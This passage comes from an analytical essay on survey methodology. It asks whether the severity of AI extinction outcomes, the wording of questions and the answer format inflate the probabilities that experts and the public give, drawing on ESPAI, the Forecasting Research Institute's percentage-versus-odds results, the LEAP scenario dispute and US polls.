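Campaigners have still drawn practical conclusions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 and recommends raising jobs, data centres and harm to children before catastrophe. Like the petition test, the groups' reactions to messages don't measure how probable people think catastrophe is.

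### A warning is also evidence

A news article, a lecture or a post like Evan Hubinger's about extinction can give people a good reason to raise their estimates of the probability of AI disaster. Readers of even a bad article can see that somebody takes the possibility seriously, which may be the most important thing a newcomer learns from it.

Modest evidence is enough to produce rises like the ones in these studies. Suppose a reader starts at 5% and the article contains evidence that is twice as probable if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds double from 1:19 to 2:19, so the reader should say 9.5%. At Harvard, where the average began near 50%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 would be enough to produce the whole rise.

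This may be too generous to the audience. Anyone who goes to hear a known advocate should expect good arguments for the advocate's side, and should raise their estimate only if the arguments are better than expected. Anyone who can predict that a lecture will raise their estimate should already have the higher estimate. The Harvard audience knew the title of the book, so it is a little suspicious that 29 people raised their estimates and only 6 lowered them. But they all heard the same talk, and one unexpectedly good talk would move most of them in the same direction.

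None of these experiments varies the severity of the outcome that people judge, because those who read the warning and those who don't are asked about the same catastrophe. Apart from the evidence people have, a warning might change how vividly they imagine that catastrophe.

One experiment tried to vary the emotion of the warning. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused only on the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceptions of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. This order held for a general rating of the risk and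 for questions about its likelihood over five and ten years. On the general rating, 2% of the control group chose "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article.

Johanna also asked readers what they had felt, and concluded that fear was the main reason for the effect. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which weakened the effect. This is the best evidence so far that fear of AI catastrophe raises the probability people give it, but it is not strong. The hopeful article described work that might prevent a catastrophe, which is a good reason to think one less likely. Fear can also result from belief, because readers who are convinced by the argument may become frightened. Johanna advises caution about the results because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so any other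 difference between the articles could explain the effect.

These experiments lack a comparison message that teaches people just as much but has a less severe ending. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about present harms don't fill this gap, because a story about biased software doesn't explain how an AI system might escape human control. A better comparison would use two versions of an article about such an escape, with the same quotes from a researcher, the same safety tests and the same steps in the escape. In one version the system would then kill billions of people, and in the other engineers would regain control of their computers after a costly month. Both groups would estimate the probability of the escape, which is the same event in both versions. Readers might infer from the worse ending that the system was more capable, so the article would have to specify its abilities. If the two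 groups still gave different estimates, the severity of the ending would be the most likely reason.

Two more versions, with the same endings but without the safety tests, would show how much people learn from the evidence. An experimenter could also vary who delivers the warning. In April 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gave 635 Chinese adults information about AI attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. The dataset records trust and fear but not probabilities.

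Such an experiment would need about 1,100 people to read each version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, assuming that severity raises estimates by 3 points, as it did in the orchard experiment, and that people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Hoes and Gilardi had large enough samples for that. No experiment on AI that varies severity alone has turned up, but one could easily have been missed because much of this research appears in preprints, dissertations and forum posts.

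People who haven't already heard a warning about AI catastrophe are also getting harder to find. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans in December 2022 to name three possible causes of human extinction, about 7% mentioned AI. By April 2023, about 12% did. Axios reported that in September 2026 millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In any experiment run since then, many people in the control group will have read a warning before the study begins.

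## Randomly varied question wordings in surveys of AI researchers

ESPAI randomly assigns respondents different wordings of its questions about extinction. Any difference between the groups' answers is therefore due to either the wording or chance, so the survey can show how far AI researchers' estimates depend on how the question is asked.

The latest published results date from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported them in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research two years later. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but does not seem to have released the results. In March 2026, the creator of a Manifold prediction market on those results, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), decided to extend the deadline because they had not appeared. *Large language models put existential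 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 figures in November.

### Three versions of one question

About half of the respondents got the general version of the extinction question, and the rest got one of the two narrower versions.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | People | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
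| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

(One passage in the paper describes the last column as the share who gave more than 10%. That can't be right, because if 51% of the second group had answered above 10%, their median would be above 10% too.)

Extinction within 100 years is a narrower event than extinction at any time, so it should get lower answers. As expected, the share of people who answered 10% or more was 6 percentage points lower, which is about 2.5 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a difference produced by chance alone). The median stayed at 5%, but it can miss shifts like this because people answer in round numbers. When many people answer 5%, the median stays there until enough people change their answers to move it to the next common answer, 10%.

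### A part with a higher median than the whole

The median probability given for extinction from losing control of AI was 10%, compared with 5% for extinction from AI of any kind. Losing control is one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the first probability cannot be higher than the second. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual respondent was inconsistent. But if researchers as a group are consistent, two random samples of them should not produce a higher median for the narrower question.

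Severity can't explain why the control version drew slightly higher answers, because both groups judged the same outcome in the same words. The unpacking effect is a better candidate. The general version leaves respondents to think of ways AI might end humanity, while the control version gives them one, losing control, though this falls well short of the full mechanism that Tim van Erven found missing.

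Another possibility is grammatical, since a question about the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction can sound as if the inability is a given. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humans will lose control, and a 20% chance of extinction if that happens. They should answer 10%, but they will answer 20% if they take the loss of control for granted.

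Chance alone may also explain the difference. The gap between 51% of 661 people and 47% of 1,321 is about 1.7 standard errors. If the wording had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in eleven. Both percentages are rounded, so the gap could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1 standard errors. The doubled median looks more impressive only because a few answers can move a median a lot. Changing between four and ten of the 661 answers from 10% to 5% would have lowered the median for loss of control below 10%, and probably to 5%.

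ESPAI produced the same two medians in 2022, when 149 people answered the general version and 162 the control version. This is limited evidence that the wording matters. If about half of all researchers would say 10% or more to either question, each median is about equally likely to be 5% or 10%, and this pattern would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

On the other hand, anyone who thinks AI could also end humanity through deliberate misuse, such as an engineered virus, should give loss of control a lower probability than AI as a whole. The share of respondents who put loss of control at 10% or more should then be below 47%, but we don't know how far below, because the survey did not ask people to divide the risk by cause. The unpacking effect, if there is one, could therefore be larger than 4 points, because asking about a narrower event should lower the answers and hide part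 of the effect.

Another pair of ESPAI questions produced an inconsistency far too large to be chance. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first, or very soon after it. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they note that the occupations group had first given dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. If that is the reason, thinking about particular jobs made full automation seem further off, probably because it requires automating every job, so each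 difficult one a person thinks of is a reason to expect delay. For extinction, each path a person thinks of is instead a reason to give a higher probability, because one path is enough.

The way of asking for a date also affected the forecasts. Respondents who named the year by which the all-tasks milestone would have a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several fixed years put it 34 years away. The two formats did not differ in how good or bad they made the milestone seem. Given how much the format alone changed the answers, a 4-point difference between two extinction questions is small and can be explained without dread.

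### What the design could have detected

Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of researchers' answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%, and that the standard deviation was 23 percentage points. The mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. A severity effect of about 3 points, like the one in the orchard experiments, could not have produced most of the spread in answers, so researchers who answered 50% or 70% must have had other reasons.

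With a standard deviation of 23 points, groups of 1,321 and 661 people are just large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in means. ESPAI therefore had enough respondents to detect an effect of severity as large as in laboratory studies, but it could not isolate that effect because no two of its question wordings differed only in severity.

Kauk put the general ESPAI question to 241 language models, five times at each reasoning setting they offered. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. The models presumably have no fear of extinction to distort their answers, but they learned from what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If dread had inflated the human figures, the models would probably repeat them. Kauk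 thinks an independent judgment unlikely for the same reason. Kauk used only one wording, but models could still be useful for testing others, because an experimenter can put hundreds of versions of a question to them for very little money.

### Extinction as one of five outcomes

All respondents also answered a question that put extinction on the same scale as good outcomes. They had to assume that machines would one day outperform human workers at every task, and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The best was "extremely good", with a surge in human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The three in between were good overall, roughly neutral and bad overall.

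Of the 2,704 people who answered in 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. 48% of the optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

The 5% median therefore doesn't depend on a question that mentions only catastrophe. If respondents had said 5% because the direct question made them dwell on the end of humanity, a list that starts with human flourishing should have lowered the number. Grace and colleagues also note that the two kinds of question got similar answers, which might mean that most people who gave some probability to "extremely bad" were thinking of extinction or something like it.

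The medians match, but fewer respondents gave high answers to the five-outcome question. On that question, 38% gave the worst outcome a probability of 10% or more, compared with 47% on the general extinction question, and the mean was 9% instead of 16.2%. Consistent respondents should have given higher answers to the five-outcome question, because it assumes that machines surpass humans at everything, which should raise the probability of disaster. "Extremely bad" is also at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment, unless someone considers disempowerment less than extremely bad.

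Catastrophic framing could explain this, since the direct question is only about catastrophe, but the answer format could too. Someone with no idea how likely extinction is might write 50% when asked about it alone, but 20% in each box when given five. Someone who starts with a high number for the worst box also has to leave less for the other four, which may lead them to reconsider. Question order could also matter, since the direct question came at the end of the survey. Everyone answered both kinds of question, with no random assignment, so the data can't separate these explanations. A future round could do so by asking a random half of the sample to divide 100% between extinction and no extinction, and the other half to divide it among extinction and several named alternatives.

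These results don't measure whether an outcome's severity raises its stated probability. The worst outcome in the list is still human extinction, and its severity could have raised the 5% in both kinds of question by the same amount. The higher figure for extremely good outcomes would be evidence against such an effect only if extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were known to be equally likely, and most of these researchers think they aren't.

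Earlier rounds provide a rough test of whether public warnings raise researchers' estimates. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and thousands of people signed two widely reported letters about the dangers of AI, one of them about extinction. Researchers' forecast of when machines would surpass humans at every task also moved 13 years earlier. Yet the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 round covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two had similar opinions to the rest. Either the warnings did not raise this group's estimates, or something else lowered them by more. Some researchers may have reacted against claims they thought exaggerated. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future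 AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but it was 2% in a 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which used the same five-outcome scale. The median for extremely good outcomes in the 2019 survey was 20%.

### What the questions presuppose, and who answers them

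Dietterich also objected in Scientific American that many of the ESPAI questions take the perspective of people who already believe AI poses an existential danger. A researcher who thinks that perspective is mistaken can't easily express that with a percentage, because even by answering 0% they accept that the question was worth asking.

The questions may raise the probabilities that respondents give. They may also cause people who dislike them to leave the survey, so that the remaining sample is more worried than the profession. Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, replied to critics in the AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025. Most of her reply is about people leaving the survey, and it is fairly strong on that point.

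The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts sent it to about 20,000 researchers and offered to pay them, and 15% took part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so the questions on extinction probably did not drive many people away. Half of the respondents rated everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction at all. The median estimate was still 5% among people who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people were unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause.

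AI Impacts also says that about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see three pages, the last of which mentioned extinction. In the worst case, all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%. Including them would then cut the share of respondents who gave it 5% or more from the published 58% to 49%, and the median would fall to just under 5%. Most of them presumably left for reasons unrelated to extinction, so the real effect should be much smaller.

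The much larger number who never opened the survey, or ignored the invitation, could also have biased the results. For the true median to be below 5%, researchers who give an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more would have to have been about 1.4 times as likely to take part as their colleagues. Differences of that size do occur. For instance, women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But people with undergraduate degrees from Asia also took part less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction. A large bias towards worried researchers seems unlikely because the invitation doesn't mention worry, but a smaller one could move the median from 5% to 4%.

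Excluding everyone with a strong interest in the subject deals well with the charge that activists filled in the survey, but does less to address the worry that the questions themselves influence the answers. The option for having thought "very little" about the subject came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this." Someone who fits that description has had perhaps a minute to form an opinion about the probability of the end of humanity. They have little to go on except the question, so its wording, its tone and the awfulness of the outcome could influence their answer more. Their 5% may also just mean "small, but I wouldn't rule it out". Some critics suspect that it stands for something thousands of times smaller, which is a matter of answer formats. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, possibly because they know more,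 or because people who find the danger plausible think about it more.

Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by a team at University College London, and concludes that they are not. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4% and says the team appears to have excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Whatever one thinks of the methods, this finding is compatible with ESPAI's, because concern is not the same as probability. ESPAI's respondents seem able to give extinction a probability of 5% and still worry about less severe problems. Asked how much concern eleven possible AI problems deserved over the next thirty years, they put the spread of false information top, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals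 were wrong came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern. That order would be strange if the badness of an outcome dominated these researchers' thinking.

### A floor under twenty-four risks

The ESPAI medians all concern one outcome. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, and the pattern in the results is harder to take at face value. The study ran from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between.

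For each risk in which they claimed expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. With no new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and the highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With pragmatic efforts, the averages were lower but still above 5% for all 24 risks, and the highest was about 12%.

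The list includes cyberattacks and weapons, where a catastrophe is easy to picture, but also toxic content, AI that works less well for some groups than others, and a lack of transparency. If the 24 catastrophes were independent and each had a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 71%, even with the safeguards. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks this way, since the catastrophes are probably correlated and nobody estimated the total. Still, such a uniform minimum across such different risks suggests that part of each estimate comes from something the risks have in common.

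They all define catastrophe very broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a comparable scale in any of eight other areas, including privacy and democratic norms. An expert could think that AI will almost certainly not kill a million people by 2030 and still put 5% on a privacy disaster. The forecasting tournaments used a much stricter definition. Saeri and colleagues put the tournament estimates at between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, and say that their own figures agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which would allow a true figure of 0.5% where their experts said 5%.

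The answer format is another common factor. People who divide 100 points among listed options tend to spread them too evenly, and an even division among five levels gives catastrophe 20%. Because the study reports averages, a minority alone can create the floor. If a quarter of the experts split their points evenly and everyone else gave catastrophe zero, the average would be 5%. Saeri and colleagues say that the experts disagreed sharply about how many points the catastrophic level deserved, so the average may not describe a typical expert.

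The strongest sign that the format matters comes from a flawed item. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system. Several experts said their answers reflected uncertainty about the question more than any judgment of the risk, and Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main charts. The estimated probability of catastrophe for this item was also above 5%, a figure that can't owe much to evidence when experts were unsure what the question meant.

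The choice of experts probably raised the figures further. Some volunteered through a public form, and only those who claimed knowledge of a risk rated it. For environmental harm, that was 34 of the 272. People who have spent years studying a danger usually think it is serious. After seeing the panel's earlier answers, doubters may then have moved their own closer to everyone else's.

Dread would also fit these results. The catastrophic level was supposed to be about equally bad for every risk, so a severity effect would raise all 24 averages by a similar amount, just as an even division of points would. But people who spread their points too evenly should also give too many to "negligible" harm, even for weapons and dangerous capabilities, where they expect serious harm. A severity effect should raise only the worst levels. Saeri and colleagues have published the data, so someone could compare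 the two ends of the scale, though an expert may also have good reasons to think that a frightening risk will do negligible harm within five years.

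## Experiments that change the answer format and keep the outcome fixed

The main reason to suspect that a researcher's 5% stands for a far smaller number is a survey of the public. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates some of the tournament's questions. Most of the graduates were from the UK and US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up results from the tournament with the institute. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

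The institute then returned to the same people with a new form of question. It first showed them ten events and their probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning at some point in life, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming a US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The medians fell enormously:

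| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | First median divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With about eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

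The outcome was extinction both times, so its severity can't explain the drop. Evidence can't explain it either, because the risk of being struck by lightning has no bearing on what AI will do. The new medians, like the superforecasters' estimates, are also far too low for dread to have added the 3 percentage points seen in the orchard experiments. Dread could still multiply an estimate, since someone who writes 1 in 30 million for extinction might have written 1 in 60 million for something harmless.

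The smaller number is strange too, and few of the graduates can have meant it. A risk of 1 in 15 million over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is less than one in a billion per year. At that rate humanity could expect to last for more than a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. The figure is also supposed to cover nuclear war and engineered viruses, not just AI.

More likely, most of them had no number in mind until asked for one, and believed something closer to "very unlikely". In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. If so, a stated 2% may not reflect a stable probability estimate.

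The answer format changed respondents' numbers more than their sense of which risks were larger. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the first format and half of it in the second. People may be able to say roughly how much of the danger comes from AI even if they have no idea how large the total danger is.

### The format and the examples

The institute changed the answer format and the examples before it at the same time. A person who has just read about lightning strikes and the chance of a newborn becoming president has rare events in mind, and might have given a very low probability even if asked for a percentage.

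Karger described a later round that suggests the examples influenced people's answers. The institute asked the public again with a different list that left out the least likely events, and several people simply chose the lowest probability they saw. Karger said they might be badly calibrated, or might be trying to say that the risk is very low. Under the second reading, "1 in 10 million" means "less likely than anything on your list", and a different list would produce a different number.

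Separating the two changes requires four groups of new people, assigned at random:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer as a percentage** | The original question | Lightning appears as 0.0003%, the newborn president as 0.00001% |
| **Answer as "1 in X"** | Only the format is new | The follow-up question |

If the format caused the low estimates, the group that answers "1 in X" without examples should give odds in the millions, and examples should make little difference to the percentages. If the examples caused them, the percentages should fall sharply when people see examples such as lightning, and people who answer "1 in X" without examples should stay near 1 in 50. The low estimates might also require both. A fifth group could answer "1 in X" after seeing a list of fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). If that group still gave odds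 in the millions, the list would be an unlikely cause.

New participants are necessary because the graduates had already answered the question once. Being asked again, this time with a page listing very rare events, could naturally lead them to suspect that their first answer was too high.

The two medians also don't show how many people changed their answers. If 49 out of 100 people say 1%, two say 2% and 49 say 10%, the median is 2%. If the first 51 then all answer 1 in 30 million in the new format and the other 49 answer 1 in 10, the median falls 600,000-fold, although almost half of the group hasn't changed its estimate. Karger described the public as having changed its beliefs a lot, which suggests a broader shift than this. Because the same people answered both versions, the institute could publish the distribution of individual changes, which would be much more informative than the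 medians.

### Do percentages pull estimates up?

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number that a person has just seen or is used to seeing. The pseudonymous critic titotal argues that percentages anchor people to the range from 1 to 99, because nearly all the percentages they see in daily life fall within it. They see odds mostly for rare events, such as winning a lottery. So a person who thinks AI could conceivably destroy humanity, but almost certainly won't, looks for a number that sounds very low, which might be 1% or 5% in percentages and one in a million in odds. Titotal observes that 0.1% sounds like a low estimate while one in a thousand, which is the same number, sounds like a high one.

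Research on risk communication supports the direction of this effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a "5% chance" as less likely or less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to convey the same faint risk in both formats would therefore state a lower probability when answering in odds. But this falls far short of explaining a factor of 600,000. The guide also advises against comparing risks in the form "1 in X" when X varies, which the institute's list of examples asked people to do. The second format therefore has problems of its own and is not neutral.

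Karger described a New York Times podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said she was an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, but when pressed on whether that meant zero, she answered "Maybe like 15%." Karger takes this as a sign that intelligent people can be badly calibrated about unlikely events. That may be right, but Khan may also have heard 30% from people in the industry, in which case 15% is a sincere and relatively optimistic answer.

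Katja Grace doubts that the problem affects ESPAI's results much. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that a researcher whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. That person seems unlikely to enter 5, the survey's usual median.

This is a good reply if the researcher has a tiny number in mind, but titotal's argument concerns people who have only a vague impression and need to turn it into a number. They might naturally write "very unlikely" as 5%. The graduates' answers offer some support for this. Their median for extinction from any cause was 5%, and since 5% is such a popular answer, probably fewer than half of them answered below it. Since at least half later wrote 1 in 15 million or less, some people probably moved from 5% or more to odds in the millions, though the examples may have pushed them towards such low numbers.

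Grace also points to the researchers who gave much higher numbers. If an answer of 5% really means a minuscule risk, it is unclear what 10% or 50% means. It would be odd if many researchers believed in a risk above 10%, almost nobody believed in one near 5%, and the rest believed in practically none. But that split is possible in a field where some people take the danger seriously and others regard it as science fiction.

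Even then, the median would fall proportionally more than the mean. On the general version of the ESPAI question, 53% of respondents answered below 10%. If all of them meant zero, the median would fall from 5% to zero. The mean would fall by less than 5.3 percentage points, because 53% of respondents would each lose less than 10 points. That would leave it at about 11% or higher, compared with the reported 16.2%. Anchoring to "a number that sounds very low" can't explain answers of 20% or 50%, so a critic who wants to dismiss the mean needs another reason to think those respondents didn't mean what they answered.

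In October 2025, Grace knew of only one observation of the drop among the graduates. Karger's earlier round with the shorter list involved the same institute and apparently the same pool of people, so it hardly counts as an independent replication. Grace also expects that, if the effect were widespread and people stood by their lower numbers, those who had thought a lot about AI's social effects would have come across other rare events and cut their estimates. But their estimates in ESPAI were no lower than anyone else's.

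That argument assumes that thinking about AI exposes people to rare events, but it may mainly expose them to other people's percentages. Someone who has spent years reading about p(doom) has seen many figures like 10% and 20%, and few comparisons with rare events such as lightning strikes. A researcher who once told colleagues "about 5%" also has some reason to keep saying it.

### Would experts' numbers fall too?

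One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought the answer format would have a smaller effect in the tournament than among the public, because most of the experts had already formed careful views about extinction and superforecasters should be better than most graduates at converting between percentages and odds. The employee admitted that the institute had paid little attention to this kind of effect beforehand and that its size was a surprise.

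The superforecasters' answers give some support to this view. Their median for extinction from AI was 0.38%, so at least half of them answered below 1%, outside the range that percentages supposedly confine people to. Their answers may still have been too high, since 0.1% also feels like a very small percentage.

titotal agreed that the effect would be smaller for experts and smaller still for superforecasters, but pointed out that a factor of nearly a million leaves a great deal of room for "smaller". Suppose that switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of a thousand and the experts' by a factor of ten thousand. The superforecasters would move from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. Both estimates would now be tiny, and the experts would be slightly less worried than the superforecasters. Nothing suggests that this would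 happen, but it satisfies everything the employee predicted.

The institute could easily run an actual test by taking experts who have never answered its questions and randomly assigning half to answer with a percentage and half with "1 in X". In September 2024, Karger said the institute had not yet tried the reference probabilities on experts or superforecasters, though it might do so later. Karger also acknowledged that the tournament had used the standard way of asking and had largely not addressed which scale suits very small probabilities.

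### Checking formats against known answers

Format experiments can show which answer is closer to the truth only for events with known frequencies, which excludes extinction but includes some other rare events. As an example, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the host of the interview, for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then revised the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. The actual figure for stings is around 1 in 50,000.

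The first guess was at least 20 times too low, and the second was off by a factor of only 1.4. Comparing an unfamiliar risk with a familiar one can therefore raise an estimate as well as lower it, and in this case it helped. As Karger noted, one person's guess shows little about how well the method works in general. Stings are also easier to reason about than AI. Rodriguez knew something about allergies and could infer that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how often advanced AI wipes out a species.

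The institute had been planning work on this problem since at least 2023. It described a difficulty with any survey about extinction in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023). People usually ignore very unlikely events or treat them as impossible, but they tend to overestimate such an event when asked to think about it. The question itself may therefore raise the estimate, whatever the answer format and however bad the outcome.

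One of the planned methods starts without numbers. A researcher names a comparison event, such as death by lightning, and asks only whether the risk in question is higher or lower. This would quickly show how seriously the graduates took their own percentages. A 2% chance is 6,000 times the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. If a graduate says 2% and then says that extinction from AI is less likely than death by lightning, at least one of the answers doesn't express what the graduate thinks.

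Stan Pinsent, replying to Morris, suggested having respondents first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. He also expected people to overstate tiny probabilities far more often than they understate them, for example by saying 0.001% when they mean 0.000001%, because they so rarely think about anything that improbable. This is plausible for percentages, but the follow-up survey shows that it may not hold for odds, where respondents can easily add too many zeros.

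The institute also planned to test whether top forecasters could make consistent judgments about tiny probabilities, and whether they could make accurate ones in simulated worlds where researchers know the answers. By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute, was leading a large experiment on forecasts of unlikely and moderately likely events. Karger said that the first few hundred people had forecast more accurately in some formats than in others, but that the pattern might not last.

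Karger hopes to start with lightning and move on to harder cases. For example, researchers could ask for the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now. Past rates are still useful for that question, but technology may change them. This would show whether a format that works for known frequencies still works as those frequencies become less relevant. Extinction would still be very different from the cases tested, because there are no past cases of it.

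The most useful addition for testing whether dread inflates the estimates would be a question about a rare but harmless event. Researchers could ask people for the percentage chance that a named stranger will win a particular lottery, without telling them that the true chance is one in several million. If people typically say 1% or 2%, then the percentage scale can produce estimates like the graduates' figure for AI even when the outcome isn't catastrophic. If they say 0% for the lottery and 2% for extinction, the scale alone doesn't explain the extinction estimate, and dread is one possible explanation. The difference could also arise because people know a good deal about lotteries and have heard arguments that AI is dangerous.

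### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In November 2025, the wording of a question caused a different problem for the institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), reported early results from LEAP, a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress through 2030. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

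As Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, the question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. A forecast of that percentage is not the probability that the scenario will happen, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

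titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. To adapt one of the examples, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share the expert expects is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

An expert who wants the best score should therefore answer 36%, because the institute scores these forecasts by squared error. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%. Neither answer is the 23% that readers wanted to know. Many panelists probably gave their own probability without doing this calculation. At least one, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question that way.

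The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the question, arguing that a vote can be scored in 2030 even if people still disagree about how fast AI progressed. It also said the error did not affect any of the report's main findings.

Bouchard also complained that even the slowest scenario included household robots able to make coffee and load a dishwasher, which might anchor people to fast progress. One of the report's authors replied that panelists who expected even less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. To show how much wording can matter, Bouchard cited the 750,000-fold drop in the graduates' estimates. The author objected that the drop came from the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities, not from how a question describes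 the possibilities. That seems right, since switching to odds has much more room to change answers near the bottom of the scale than an answer of 23%. The author added that the institute was testing both wording and the way people enter their answers on LEAP's own panel, which includes experts and superforecasters.

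## Public polls on human extinction from AI

Pollsters rarely ask the public for a probability of extinction. Most ask how concerned people are about it or whether it is likely. Some ask which of several causes is most likely, or have people name causes themselves. Depending on the question, between a few per cent and nearly three-quarters of Americans seem to regard AI as a threat to human existence.

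### Concern, risk and likelihood

The highest figure comes from a question about concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". A person can accept that AI "could potentially threaten" survival and still think it almost certainly won't cause human extinction.

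Two weeks earlier, Politico polled 2,064 adults about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that it could, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate, a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

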